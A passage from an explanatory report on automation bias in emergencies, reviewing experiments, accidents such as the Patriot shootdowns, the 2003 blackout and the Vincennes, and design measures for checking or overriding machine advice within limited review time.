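So descriptions protected people from bad advice partly by making all advice less influential. Clinicians still paid some attention to the unbiased model's flags, but non-experts hardly did. In Copenhagen, where the model found more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers, weaker advice would probably have been worse. A description makes most sense when the person has good evidence of their own, or when the decision depends on a value judgement that the machine should not make. Being told "risk of violence" or "8 percent chance of flooding", rather than "call for police help", leaves a person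 to decide how high the risk must be before acting.

The instructions may have had a stronger effect partly because participants saw one in every case, not only because of the wording. When the model favoured medical help, participants in the instruction groups saw a recommendation to send it, while those in the description groups saw no flag. Participants also read short written summaries without a time limit, and the researchers excluded anyone who finished in under five minutes. A dispatcher with a frightened caller on the phone may consider a flag less carefully.

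### Time pressure

The evidence is mixed on whether people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The participants did this once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, they had a 10-second countdown for half of the images.

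The AI's advice reduced the typical error in people's estimates from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But laboratories also need to know whether a sample has at least 25 percent tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. Here, people changed a right answer to match a wrong AI estimate in 38 of 560 cases, or about 7 percent, and changed a wrong answer to match a right one in only 29. An AI can therefore improve people's estimates while making their yes-or-no decisions slightly worse. The same could happen with a flood forecast near an evacuation threshold.

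These harmful changes were no more common with the countdown (19) than without it (19). Rosbach and colleagues report that the errors were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but with so few cases and such varied errors, that difference could easily be chance. The evidence that people gave the AI more weight under time pressure is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring its estimate) to 1 (adopting it), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Raising the AI's estimate by 10 points moved the person's final answer up by about 4 points without the countdown and 5 with it.

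The study also had no group that repeated the task without the AI. Everyone worked alone first and with the AI two weeks later. Some people would have changed their answers the second time anyway, so the AI may not have caused all 38 harmful changes or all 29 helpful ones.

Earlier studies found conflicting effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite Rice and colleagues (2008), who found that people depended more on automation when short of time, and Rieger and Manzey (2022), who found that people depended on it less. The Copenhagen dispatchers were under real time pressure and barely responded to the alerts, while the volunteers in the smoky corridor all followed the robot.

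One possible explanation is that people respond differently to advice that arrives before they have formed their own view. The robot was already pointing when the volunteers opened the door, and the pathologists saw the AI's estimate while looking at each image. The dispatchers, however, had been questioning the caller for over a minute before the advice came, and at Überlingen the Tupolev's crew had already started to descend when TCAS told them to climb. Haste may make people stick to the first answer they have, whether it is the machine's or their own. No experiment described here tested this directly, but a study could easily do so by showing the same advice at different moments under the same deadline.

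With the countdown, the pathologists' average error was still lower with the AI than without it, so relying more on a machine under time pressure is not always a mistake.

### Effort and accountability

People may avoid checking AI advice because checking takes effort. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work. It also says the size and persistence of automation bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and accountability.

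The full results of that experiment are less worrying. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had online workers check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures but presented them as an AI's suggestions. Some participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to enter the right one. As expected, those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer figures. But their accuracy was slightly higher, 68 percent compared with 66, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. In a fuller statistical analysis, accuracy was about the same in both groups. A little effort may discourage careless overrides as well as useful ones, so an agency that requires a written reason for each override needs to count both kinds.

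Whether participants caught an error depended more on the kind of error than on their effort. They caught 82 percent of typos, such as swapped digits, and about 77 percent of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the accounting rules. Similarly, a county official could notice that a flood forecast names the wrong river, but would probably miss an error in how the model handles saturated soil.

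People who were sceptical of AI did better in this experiment, but the design favoured them because four of the seven tables that counted had a wrong suggestion. For example, a sceptic might reject 70 percent of wrong suggestions and 20 percent of right ones, while a more trusting person might reject 60 percent and 10 percent. With four wrong suggestions out of seven, the sceptic would get 5.2 right on average and the trusting person 5.1. With five wrong out of 100, the sceptic would get 79.5 right and the trusting person 88.5. This result is therefore not a good reason for an agency with an accurate system to choose reviewers who distrust AI.

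Offering a £0.75 bonus to the most accurate 10 percent of participants had no meaningful effect, though the prize may have been too small to make many people work harder.

Professional pilots face much higher stakes, but making them accountable did not clearly help either. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed different accountability demands on pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the feeling may not have caused the checking, because conscientious people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. When explaining their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" evidence that had not been there, so an inquiry should compare a commander's account with the system's records.

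Adding a second person is another common safeguard. In a further experiment by Skitka, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, with both members of each pair responsible for monitoring the instruments. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as the people working alone. Ordering students to verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did displaying the word "verify" with each one. Explaining automation bias to them cut commission errors from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. It is probably easier to remember to check an instruction than to keep looking for something the aid has not flagged.

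Language models may also influence people in a less obvious way, by shifting their opinions as they write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people wrote with a chatbot's help, and both their texts and their opinions moved towards its suggestions. An official who drafts a briefing with a chatbot could similarly become more convinced of the chatbot's assessment without deciding to defer to it.

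### Students, experts and commanders

Many of these participants were students or online workers with nothing at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this matters a great deal. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that suited their expertise, while five of the nine had online workers judging matters they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. When studies did find the bias in experts doing their usual work, the effect was much weaker.

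Expertise still isn't a reliable defence. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine were experts, and the clinicians in Adam and colleagues' experiment followed biased instructions much as other people did. In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2021), people supervised drones that explained their actions. Online workers understood 62.5 percent of the situation when the drones acted correctly, but only 23 percent when the drones made a wrong decision. Five domain experts also accepted the drones' mistake in that scenario, believing a person was present when nobody was.

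Expertise probably helps when it is relevant and people use it before accepting the advice. Clinicians' medical knowledge only partly covers the decision whether to send the police. The pilots knew the other signs of an engine fire but apparently did not act on them. In the pathology study, more experienced people relied less on the AI. That protects them when the AI is wrong but may lead them to reject good advice, and the study did not establish which effect was larger.

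It is also hard to know from simulations how people would behave in real danger. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) warns that the data are of uncertain value if participants don't find the emergency convincing. Experiments usually include far more machine errors than a good system would make, because researchers need enough errors to study. In Skitka's simulator the aid failed at 12 percent of events, and the pathologists' AI was substantially wrong on about half of the images. People who use a system that fails once a year may check it less than these participants did, and would have less practice at catching its mistakes.

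The Copenhagen trial deserves the most weight as evidence about working emergency staff, because trained dispatchers were handling real calls. It found that they relied too little on the alerts. But it tested one model in one city, and the dispatchers had six weeks of training for their job and little for the alerts, so it would be rash to conclude that emergency staff generally ignore machines.

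None of these experiments resembles the decision in Lee County, where several officials debated an order that would disrupt thousands of lives for more than a day. Participants mostly worked alone or in pairs, decided within minutes, and did not have to face the public afterwards. The experiments are better evidence about decisions by dispatchers or control room operators than about evacuation orders. Emergency managers can learn from them which errors to look for, but not how often officials in their position would make those errors.

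Services that handle many emergencies can measure this themselves by copying the Copenhagen design. They can run a new system silently on a random half of cases, record what it would have recommended, and compare the results with those from cases where staff saw its advice. They need enough calls to detect a realistic improvement, and should count both the errors that staff corrected and those they introduced. A county that rarely faces a major hurricane cannot learn this way, but its officials could practise on disguised replays of past storms, as grid operators could.

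## Accidents in which people trusted a wrong machine

Experiments can measure how often people follow bad advice, but the participants are rarely in real danger. Accident investigators can't measure how often such errors happen, because they start from a disaster, but they can establish what the machine showed, what else people could have known, and how long they had. The term "automation bias" fits these accidents only if the people involved had evidence against the machine, time to consider it, and the freedom to act on it. If they lacked any of these, the fault lies mainly with whoever designed the system, trained its users or wrote their rules.

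### A minute to decide over Kuwait

At 2:48 am on 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army crew in Kuwait was using a Patriot air defence system to watch for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on their radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar equipment, was coming straight at them. Patriot sent a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew, who had about a minute to decide, fired and killed the pilot and navigator of a British Tornado that was descending towards its base, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

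The British board of inquiry found many contributory factors. Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were based on the many types available worldwide, and were so broad that a jet coming in to land could meet them. The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered Patriot's identification query, had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into this Patriot. The Patriot crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace.

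The crew deferred to a wrong warning, but this was hardly a commission error, because nothing in front of them clearly contradicted it. The missing reply was one of the criteria that the computer used to identify missiles, so it was not independent confirmation, though it may have looked like it. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they followed the rules of engagement. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed, but a crew that waits while a real missile approaches may die.

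The Patriot crews' commanders had better evidence than the crews did. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a month, while Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles. If just one sortie in 10,000 had looked like a missile and failed to answer the friend-or-foe query, about four friendly aircraft would have set off warnings, compared with nine real missiles, so nearly a third of the warnings would have been false. Someone who works this out before a war has time to demand narrower criteria or a second source of information, which a crew with one minute left does not.

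### A safeguard that fired a missile

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. After the Tornado's loss, units kept their systems in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted another check before any shot.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years of experience with Patriot and similar systems, describes another death. Radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing several units from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He only wanted them to prepare, but he had forgotten, or did not know, that a ready launcher would fire automatically. The interceptor flew towards the supposed missile, searched for a target with its own seeker and hit a US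 Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, saying he had enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this judgment hindsight bias. Automation bias explains little of this accident, because the officer never decided to trust the track enough to fire. The new safeguard had turned an order to prepare into an order to shoot, and nobody had made sure he understood this.

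Hawley had a stake in the question, because he had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode and the accidents seemed to prove him right. But the Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion. It found that a largely automatic protocol, with operators trained to trust the software, was suited to heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

Patriot also had successes to weigh against the accidents. The Board judged that it had definitely stopped eight of the nine ballistic missiles and probably the ninth, so nine of its 11 engagements were against real threats. If the crews had never fired, three airmen would have lived and nine missiles would have got through. After the second shootdown, the Air Force required crews to get its approval for every shot. Hawley says this in effect removed Patriot from the fight, because ballistic missiles often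 arrive too soon for anyone to ask permission. No more came, so nobody found out whether the new rule would have let missiles through.

The Board's remedy was to give operators more control. Hawley doubts that this is enough, because people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely requires them to act. A general had asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". According to Hawley, by 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the system but had not made their training much longer, and similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

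The two views are compatible if the rules depend on the threat. Automatic fire makes sense against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, when operators could not keep up. Human approval makes more sense when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, if the crew has independent evidence to check. In Kuwait, an extra person looking at the same symbol would probably have added only delay.

### Ninety minutes without an alarm

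On 14 August 2003, up to 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost electricity, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). The blackout began in Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy. Its operators could not watch thousands of readings at once, so they relied on a computer to sound an alarm when a power line failed or a measurement passed its limit. That afternoon the alarm software froze. The rest of the system kept collecting mostly valid data, so nothing on the screens showed that the alarm software had failed.

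The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* reconstructs the afternoon from computer records and recorded phone calls:

| Time | On the grid | In FirstEnergy's control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | | The last valid alarm arrives |
| 14:27 | A major line to a neighbouring utility, AEP, fails and reconnects | No alarm |
| 14:32 | | AEP calls about the line; operators say they have seen nothing |
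| 15:05 | A second major line fails | No alarm |
| 15:19 | | AEP calls again with confirmation from its site; operators reply that they have no alarm and see no problem |
| 15:32 | A third major line fails | No alarm |
| 15:35–15:36 | | Two power plants, another FirstEnergy control centre and the regional grid coordinator call |
| 15:41 | The line to AEP fails for good | No alarm |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells computer staff that nothing seems to be updating |
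| 16:06 | Another major line fails and the blackout spreads out of control | |

All three lines were carrying loads within their emergency limits, but they failed because they touched trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. With each failure, more power flowed through the remaining lines. To have any chance of preventing the wider blackout, operators needed to cut at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron by about 15:46, about 40 minutes after the failure at 15:05. They did not know they needed to act.

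This was an omission error, and it fits the label of automation bias better than either Patriot shootdown does. The operators had contrary evidence from several callers, more than an hour to investigate, and the authority to cut off customers in an emergency. They dismissed what callers told them because their alarms were silent. The silent alarms also affected the judgement of a neighbouring utility, AEP, which decided to treat some of its own fault records as a "fluke" after FirstEnergy repeated at 15:19 that it saw no problem.

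Dismissing the first call was more reasonable than it looks. Suppose the odds were 1,000 to 1 against the alarm system being dead that afternoon, and a call reporting a fault that had set off no alarm was 20 times as likely if the system was dead as if it was working. One call would bring the odds down to 50 to 1 against. If the calls were independent, a second would make the odds 5 to 2 against, and a third 8 to 1 in favour.

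By 15:36 the staff as a group had received more than enough calls to conclude that the alarms weren't working. But operators rarely told each other about the calls, they kept separate handwritten logs, and one of them worked across the hall. An operator who had heard about only one call could still believe that the alarms were working. Even at odds of 50 to 1 against a failure, checking the status of a few lines by hand would have been worth a few minutes.

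The operators' colleagues and employer had also failed them. FirstEnergy's computer staff knew by 14:54 that two servers had crashed. They restarted one at 15:08 and believed it was working, but did not ask the control room whether the alarms had come back. The alarm software had failed before, yet FirstEnergy had no automatic warning for such a failure. The operators had learned on the job and had no simulator training for emergencies.

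The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check. But its system for estimating the state of the grid was not working for most of the afternoon, at first because an analyst fixed a fault, forgot to switch automatic updates back on and went to lunch. Two control rooms had therefore lost their main tools for spotting trouble, for unrelated reasons.

*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the grid reliability body NERC, was harsher about the operators, calling them "complicit" for not noticing that new alarms had stopped. They share the blame, but replacing them would have left the next shift with the same silent failure. A test signal from the alarm system every five minutes would have revealed the problem by about 14:20, as long as someone was responsible for noticing when the signal stopped.

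### Ambulances the computer had lost

The staff who used the London Ambulance Service's computer system did not trust it, although its failure in 1992 looks like another case of people relying too much on a computer. On Monday 26 October, the service switched fully to software that chose which ambulance to send to each call. The software needed accurate data on where every vehicle was and whether it was free. It often lacked this data because of radio black spots, overloaded channels, faulty equipment, and crews who pressed the wrong button or took a different vehicle.

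As the computer lost track of ambulances, it made worse choices and produced more error messages, which slowed it down further. Callers rang back to ask where their ambulance was, which delayed answers to new calls. The average wait for an answer peaked at about ten minutes, according to the South West Thames Regional Health Authority's *Report of the Inquiry Into The London Ambulance Service* (1993). Some calls disappeared, and more than one ambulance arrived at the same incident (Watts, *Report prompts resignation of ambulance boss*, 1993). The inquiry noted that no coroner's court had found that a late ambulance caused a death.

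Managers suggested that the two days of trouble had been unusually busy, but the service carried fewer emergency patients than on an average October day. They also blamed crews for deliberately misusing the system. The inquiry found no direct evidence of this and thought any misuse was only one of many factors.

The computer had worked the same way for weeks, but before 26 October staff kept printed copies of each call, corrected the vehicle records by hand and overrode bad choices. That day the service removed the paper, moved staff to unfamiliar positions, separated the people who assigned ambulances from those who spoke to crews, and merged three divisions into one. It also decided to use only the allocations the system proposed.

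A simple model shows why removing the corrections could do so much damage. Suppose that each hour a share *u* of the correct vehicle records go wrong, and staff correct a share *v* of the wrong ones. The share of wrong records will settle at *u*/(*u* + *v*). If *u* is 5 percent and *v* is 45 percent, a tenth of the records will be wrong. If staff can correct only 5 percent an hour, the share will climb towards half, even though the computer makes no more mistakes than before. In London, errors also led to more errors, so *u* probably rose as well.

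The service changed several things at once, so nobody can say how much harm came from the loss of overrides alone. The staff clearly did not suffer from automation bias, since the inquiry found that they had no confidence in the system and expected it to fail. Their scepticism was of little use, though, because the new arrangements made it extremely difficult for them to intervene.

The managers come closer to fitting the label. They had months to consider the evidence and could have delayed the launch, but they ignored advice from many outside sources that the timetable was too tight. On launch day, 81 reported problems were still open, including two that the service had classed as severe enough to prevent normal operation. But the managers were under heavy pressure to improve response times, and the inquiry described a culture of "fear of failure". They may have pressed ahead because they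 were afraid to postpone, rather than because they trusted the computer.

The Alabama emergency manager's mistaken chatbot graphic of Hurricane Isaias is a much clearer case. He had the official forecast to check it against, and nothing in the third-hand account suggests that anyone made him use a chatbot. Retraining London's dispatchers to be more sceptical would have achieved nothing, but a county that wanted to prevent errors like the manager's could reasonably start with his habits.

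### Correct data aboard the Vincennes

If trusting the machine caused the Patriot accidents, a military service that trains people to rely on their own judgement should have fewer of them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's ship-defence system. Both can identify threats and fire at them without human action. Army guidance in 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. The Navy assigns several sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do so itself, and stresses in training that the equipment can fail.

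On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and the crew had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. They mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The decision to fire came about four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar.

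The people were wrong and the data were right, which seems like the opposite of automation bias, but the Aegis display also made changes in altitude hard to see, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times, in their heads or on paper, in the middle of a battle. An engineer who had served in combat had argued for including this information while the system was being designed in the 1970s, but was unsuccessful.

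According to one reconstruction, Aegis had also given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. When the crew asked about the old number, they would have received a correct report that an aircraft was descending, but it would have described the Navy aircraft. Others think the crew misread the falling distance to the airliner as a falling altitude. Either way, calling the data correct gives the machine too much credit, because a correct number is of little use if people can easily attach it to the wrong object.

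*Machine Failing* traces the accident largely to a procurement process in which sailors saw the design too late to change it. It notes that the official inquiry mentioned the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentioned the main contractor. Those counts are good evidence of where investigators looked, but not of what caused the accident. A better display would have made the error less likely, but the crew had also been warned of an attack and was already in a battle. The Navy's official account emphasized "scenario fulfilment", in which people unconsciously reinterpret evidence to fit the attack they expect.

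The comparison between the two services is weaker than it first appears. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1991 Navy training manual that warns sailors about faulty friend-or-foe equipment and tells them to send aircraft to investigate. But if time is short and no correct reply comes, the manual tells them to assume the contact is an enemy. A sceptical Navy crew in the Patriot operators' position, with a minute left and nobody to ask, might therefore have fired too. The Navy's approach helps most when crews have time to investigate.

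### What one correct override can prove

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons, recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and that the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the warning to be false.

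Petrov's response to a false warning in 1983 shows why the power to overrule a machine can matter, and people often cite it as proof that humans should have that power. But one correct override is almost no evidence of how well a person uses it. An officer who dismisses every warning would certainly have made the right decision that day. An officer who dismisses 90 percent of false warnings and 10 percent of real ones would have had a 90 percent chance of doing so. The correct outcome is therefore slightly more likely with the careless officer. Petrov may have reasoned very well, but the evidence for that has to come from his reasons rather than the result.

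The case for overriding also depends on how often the officer would reject a real warning, which can't be learned from a false alarm. No Soviet officer ever faced a real American nuclear attack, so nobody could measure this.

Doubting launch warnings can still be a sensible general habit, largely regardless of Petrov's skill. US warning computers also produced a false report of a major Soviet attack in 1979, partly because of data from a training tape. If false warnings come once in ten years and real attacks once in a thousand years, about 99 percent of warnings are false. Answering a false one with missiles could start a nuclear war. A hurricane forecast differs in both respects, because it includes an estimate of its uncertainty and a county can survive a needless evacuation. The circumstances that justified Petrov's doubt therefore don't apply to an official who doubts the surge forecast.

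Famous cases are also a biased sample, because people remember a correct override that may have prevented a war, but correct decisions to follow routine warnings rarely make the news. The Tupolev crew at Überlingen also went against a machine's advice, but in that case the advice was correct.

A service that makes the same kind of decision every day can run a trial instead of relying on famous cases. Before October 1992, London's managers could have run a randomised trial, as Copenhagen later did, by sending the computer's choice of ambulance in half of the less urgent cases where dispatchers disagreed with it. They would then have known how much the dispatchers' overrides helped, if at all, before taking away the power to override.

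## How a commander can check, stop or replace the advice

An organisation has to fit its checks on AI advice to the time available, because a crew with one minute to decide can't check the advice the way a control room with an hour can. It also has to decide what happens when that time runs out, and what its staff will do if the AI fails.

### Fifteen minutes to decide

The review window is the lead time minus the time needed to carry out the action. Suppose a grid operator gets a warning 30 minutes before a solar storm arrives, and disconnecting the lines in the plan takes 15 minutes. That leaves 15 minutes for review. If reading the warning takes three minutes and reaching the manager who approves the switching takes four, eight minutes remain to check the warning and decide.

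Switching takes the same time however short the warning is, so a shorter warning leaves less time for review. Cutting the warning from 30 minutes to 20 cuts the review window from 15 minutes to five. SWPC's warnings for strong storms typically give 15 to 45 minutes, so the same operator could have half an hour to decide in one storm and no time in the next.

Average times also make the time for review look longer than it is. If the switching usually takes 15 minutes but takes 22 minutes one time in ten, an operator who wants to finish in time nine times out of ten has only eight minutes for review. Any delay in the warning shortens it further.

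A plan can set a different procedure for each length of warning:

| Warning | Time left for review | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | The operator checks the warning, and the manager approves the switching before it starts |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | The switching starts after five minutes unless the manager stops it |
| 15 minutes | None | The operator starts at once under a standing order, and the manager can still stop the switching |
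| 10 minutes | None, and the switching cannot finish | The operator starts at once with the most important lines |

Requiring approval is risky because the manager may not answer. Suppose 30 percent of warnings come before a storm that would do 20 units of damage, and switching prevents that damage but always causes a loss of 1 unit. When the manager doesn't answer, the average loss is 6 units if the plan requires approval and 1 unit if it goes ahead unless stopped. If the manager misses one warning in ten, requiring approval adds half a unit to the average loss per warning. The manager can make the same checks under either plan.

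The cost-loss rule can determine what should happen if nobody responds to the AI's advice. If damage is likely enough to justify acting without further information, the action should go ahead unless someone stops it. If damage is less likely than that, or if a wrong action could kill people, the action should wait for approval.

The power to stop an action is useful only if the action can be safely reversed. An operator can reconnect a power line within minutes, but turning back a half-evacuated town could leave people on the road when the flood arrives. If an action is easy to reverse, starting early can give more time for checking. With 20 minutes' warning, an operator who starts switching at once can keep checking throughout the 15 minutes of work and reconnect the lines if the warning proves false.

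With ten minutes' warning, staff could disconnect about 16 of 24 lines if each took equally long, so the order of the list matters. They could instead act on an earlier, less certain warning, but they would then switch lines needlessly more often.

### A second source with different errors

Suppose one system gives the right yes-or-no recommendation in 95 cases out of 100, a second does so in 90, and their errors are independent. They will agree in 86 cases and be right in more than 99 percent of those, so agreement is strong reassurance. In the other 14 cases, the first system will still be right about two-thirds of the time, so disagreement is a poor reason to override it. An official who followed the second system whenever the two disagreed would make ten errors in 100 cases instead of five.

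The official should instead spend the review window on the cases where the two systems disagree. If both results are on the same screen, comparing them takes seconds, and only the 14 cases need a longer look. The comparison is less useful if both systems use the same data.

A person can check a machine's advice if they have information that the machine lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied a child abuse hotline whose risk-scoring tool sometimes displayed wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. They could compare the score with the caller's account. A duty officer who has only the forecast on the screen has no such information to check it against.

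An official who asks a language model to check another system's forecast may not be getting an independent second opinion. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) examines whether language models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on what their own analysis tools report. If a model accepts the forecast as fact, its agreement is not further evidence that the forecast is right. Giving the model the raw measurements without the forecast would make its answer more independent.

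### Letting the machine answer "unknown"

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) summarises research which found that people over-rely on a machine more often when it doesn't indicate how confident it is in each case. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that displaying confidence did not significantly improve how well people and machines performed together. A confidence level may be more useful for deciding which cases a person should review.

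Suppose a system that is right in 95 of 100 cases marks 80 of them as certain and 20 as uncertain, with one error among the certain cases and four among the uncertain ones. A reviewer catches half of the wrong recommendations and overrides a tenth of the right ones:

| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Right recommendations overridden | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 certain | 0.5 | 7.9 | 7.4 fewer right |
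| 20 uncertain | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 more right |

The same reviewer does a lot of harm when checking recommendations labelled "certain" and a little good when checking those labelled "uncertain". Reviewing only the uncertain ones also cuts review time by four-fifths. This approach depends on accurate labels, so the organisation has to keep counting how often "certain" recommendations turn out wrong.

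A system should also alert someone when it doesn't know the answer. Clinicians missed more cases when an uncertain AI withheld its advice, probably because they took its silence to mean nothing was wrong. A flood system that cannot produce a reliable forecast should sound an alert and name the person who must make the forecast instead. This delays decisions in the hardest cases, and the person's forecast may be less accurate than the system's best guess. Officials can reduce that risk by keeping the guess available and labeling it as a guess.

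### Writing down an estimate first

In a 1992 experiment described by Jovchevski and colleagues, an electronic checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the healthy engine during a simulated engine fire, and 75 percent of them did. Only 25 percent of the pilots who used a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The traditional checklist may have required pilots to look at the instruments themselves.

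Designers can recreate some of that effect with *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think before they accept advice. A common method is to have them record their own answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did. It most helped people who enjoy demanding thought, and participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

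Cognitive forcing does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients would become violent, and three kinds of cognitive forcing failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O’Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist for slowing down medical diagnosis, without any AI. The checklist did not reduce errors, although the doctors interviewed liked it and thought it made them more careful. Whether staff like or dislike such a method is therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

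Recording an estimate first can also make people cling to it. This may partly explain why people in Berger and colleagues' datasets, who answered before seeing the AI's advice, so often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. Someone who has signed a decision of "no evacuation" may find it even harder to switch.

So this method fits officials who have their own evidence and are about as good as the machine. It may not take extra time if they write their estimate while the forecast is still running. They can also write down what would change their mind, such as a reading above 5 metres at the upstream gauge. If the forecast then shows that reading, following the forecast means carrying out their own plan, which may be easier than admitting a mistake.

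### Questions and objections from the machine

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish people who never look at evidence against the machine's advice from people who look at it and follow the advice anyway. They propose two tools that could help with both problems. A *reflection machine* presents the user with questions, such as why the system made this recommendation or what it might have overlooked, and a *defeater* displays a reason to doubt the recommendation.

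An *undercutting* defeater gives a reason to doubt the basis of the recommendation, for example that three of the eight upstream gauges have sent no data for an hour. A *rebutting* defeater gives evidence for a different conclusion, for example that the river is falling where the forecast shows it rising. Both kinds would have been useful to FirstEnergy's operators, whose screens looked normal after their alarms had stopped working.

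Jovchevski and colleagues argue for these tools mostly on philosophical grounds, and they do not report a trial of either one in an emergency. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes related research in which asking people to consider why an AI's suggestion might be wrong reduced over-reliance more than standard explanations did. It also warns that interrupting people too much can overload them and make their work worse.

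Even a few defeaters can overload officials with false objections. If a system has five defeaters and each raises a false objection to 10 percent of correct recommendations, 41 percent of those recommendations will draw at least one objection, assuming the false objections are independent. Officials would then either waste much of the review window on false objections or get into the habit of dismissing them. A system should display only objections strong enough to change the decision, and its managers should count how often each objection leads to a wrong override.

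The drawback of questions is the time they take to answer. A good one might take a minute, which is reasonable in a 15-minute window but impossible in an earthquake. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that their tools need some spare time and that staff may start answering mandatory questions mechanically. They suggest follow-up questions based on what the user wrote. These would be harder to answer mechanically but would take more time.

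They also object to rules that require officials to justify every departure from a recommendation, because people may stop disagreeing to avoid the paperwork. One way to prevent this is to ask for a one-line explanation whether the official follows the recommendation or rejects it. The explanation should cite evidence, since "the system is usually right" can be a good reason to follow a recommendation but does not show that anyone checked it.

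Contrary evidence should not always make people distrust the machine. If a flood forecast is usually right and one resident phones to say the river looks calm, an official who considers the call and still follows the forecast has made a sensible decision.

### A rule for disagreement

A check does not help if the disagreement it starts lasts longer than the time available for review. The plan has to set when discussion ends and whose decision then stands. In the 15-minute example, switching could start at minute 12, leaving three minutes in reserve, unless the manager has given a reason from a short list, such as a failed sensor or a fault elsewhere on the grid.

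The rule could let officials add a low-risk precaution on their own judgement but require a listed reason to cancel one that the machine recommends. This prevents the most harmful wrong overrides, which cancel a needed precaution, but leads to some needless precautions. It would be a bad rule for actions with serious side effects, such as disconnecting so many power lines that an ordinary fault could black out a city.

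A shorter window also means fewer checks. With 15 minutes, an operator could record an estimate while the data load, compare a second forecast, look into any objection and phone a neighbouring control room. With five, the operator may only have time to compare the second forecast and confirm that the sensors are working. Planners should decide before an emergency which checks to drop, because an operator who tries to do them all in five minutes may finish none.

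### How often language models guess

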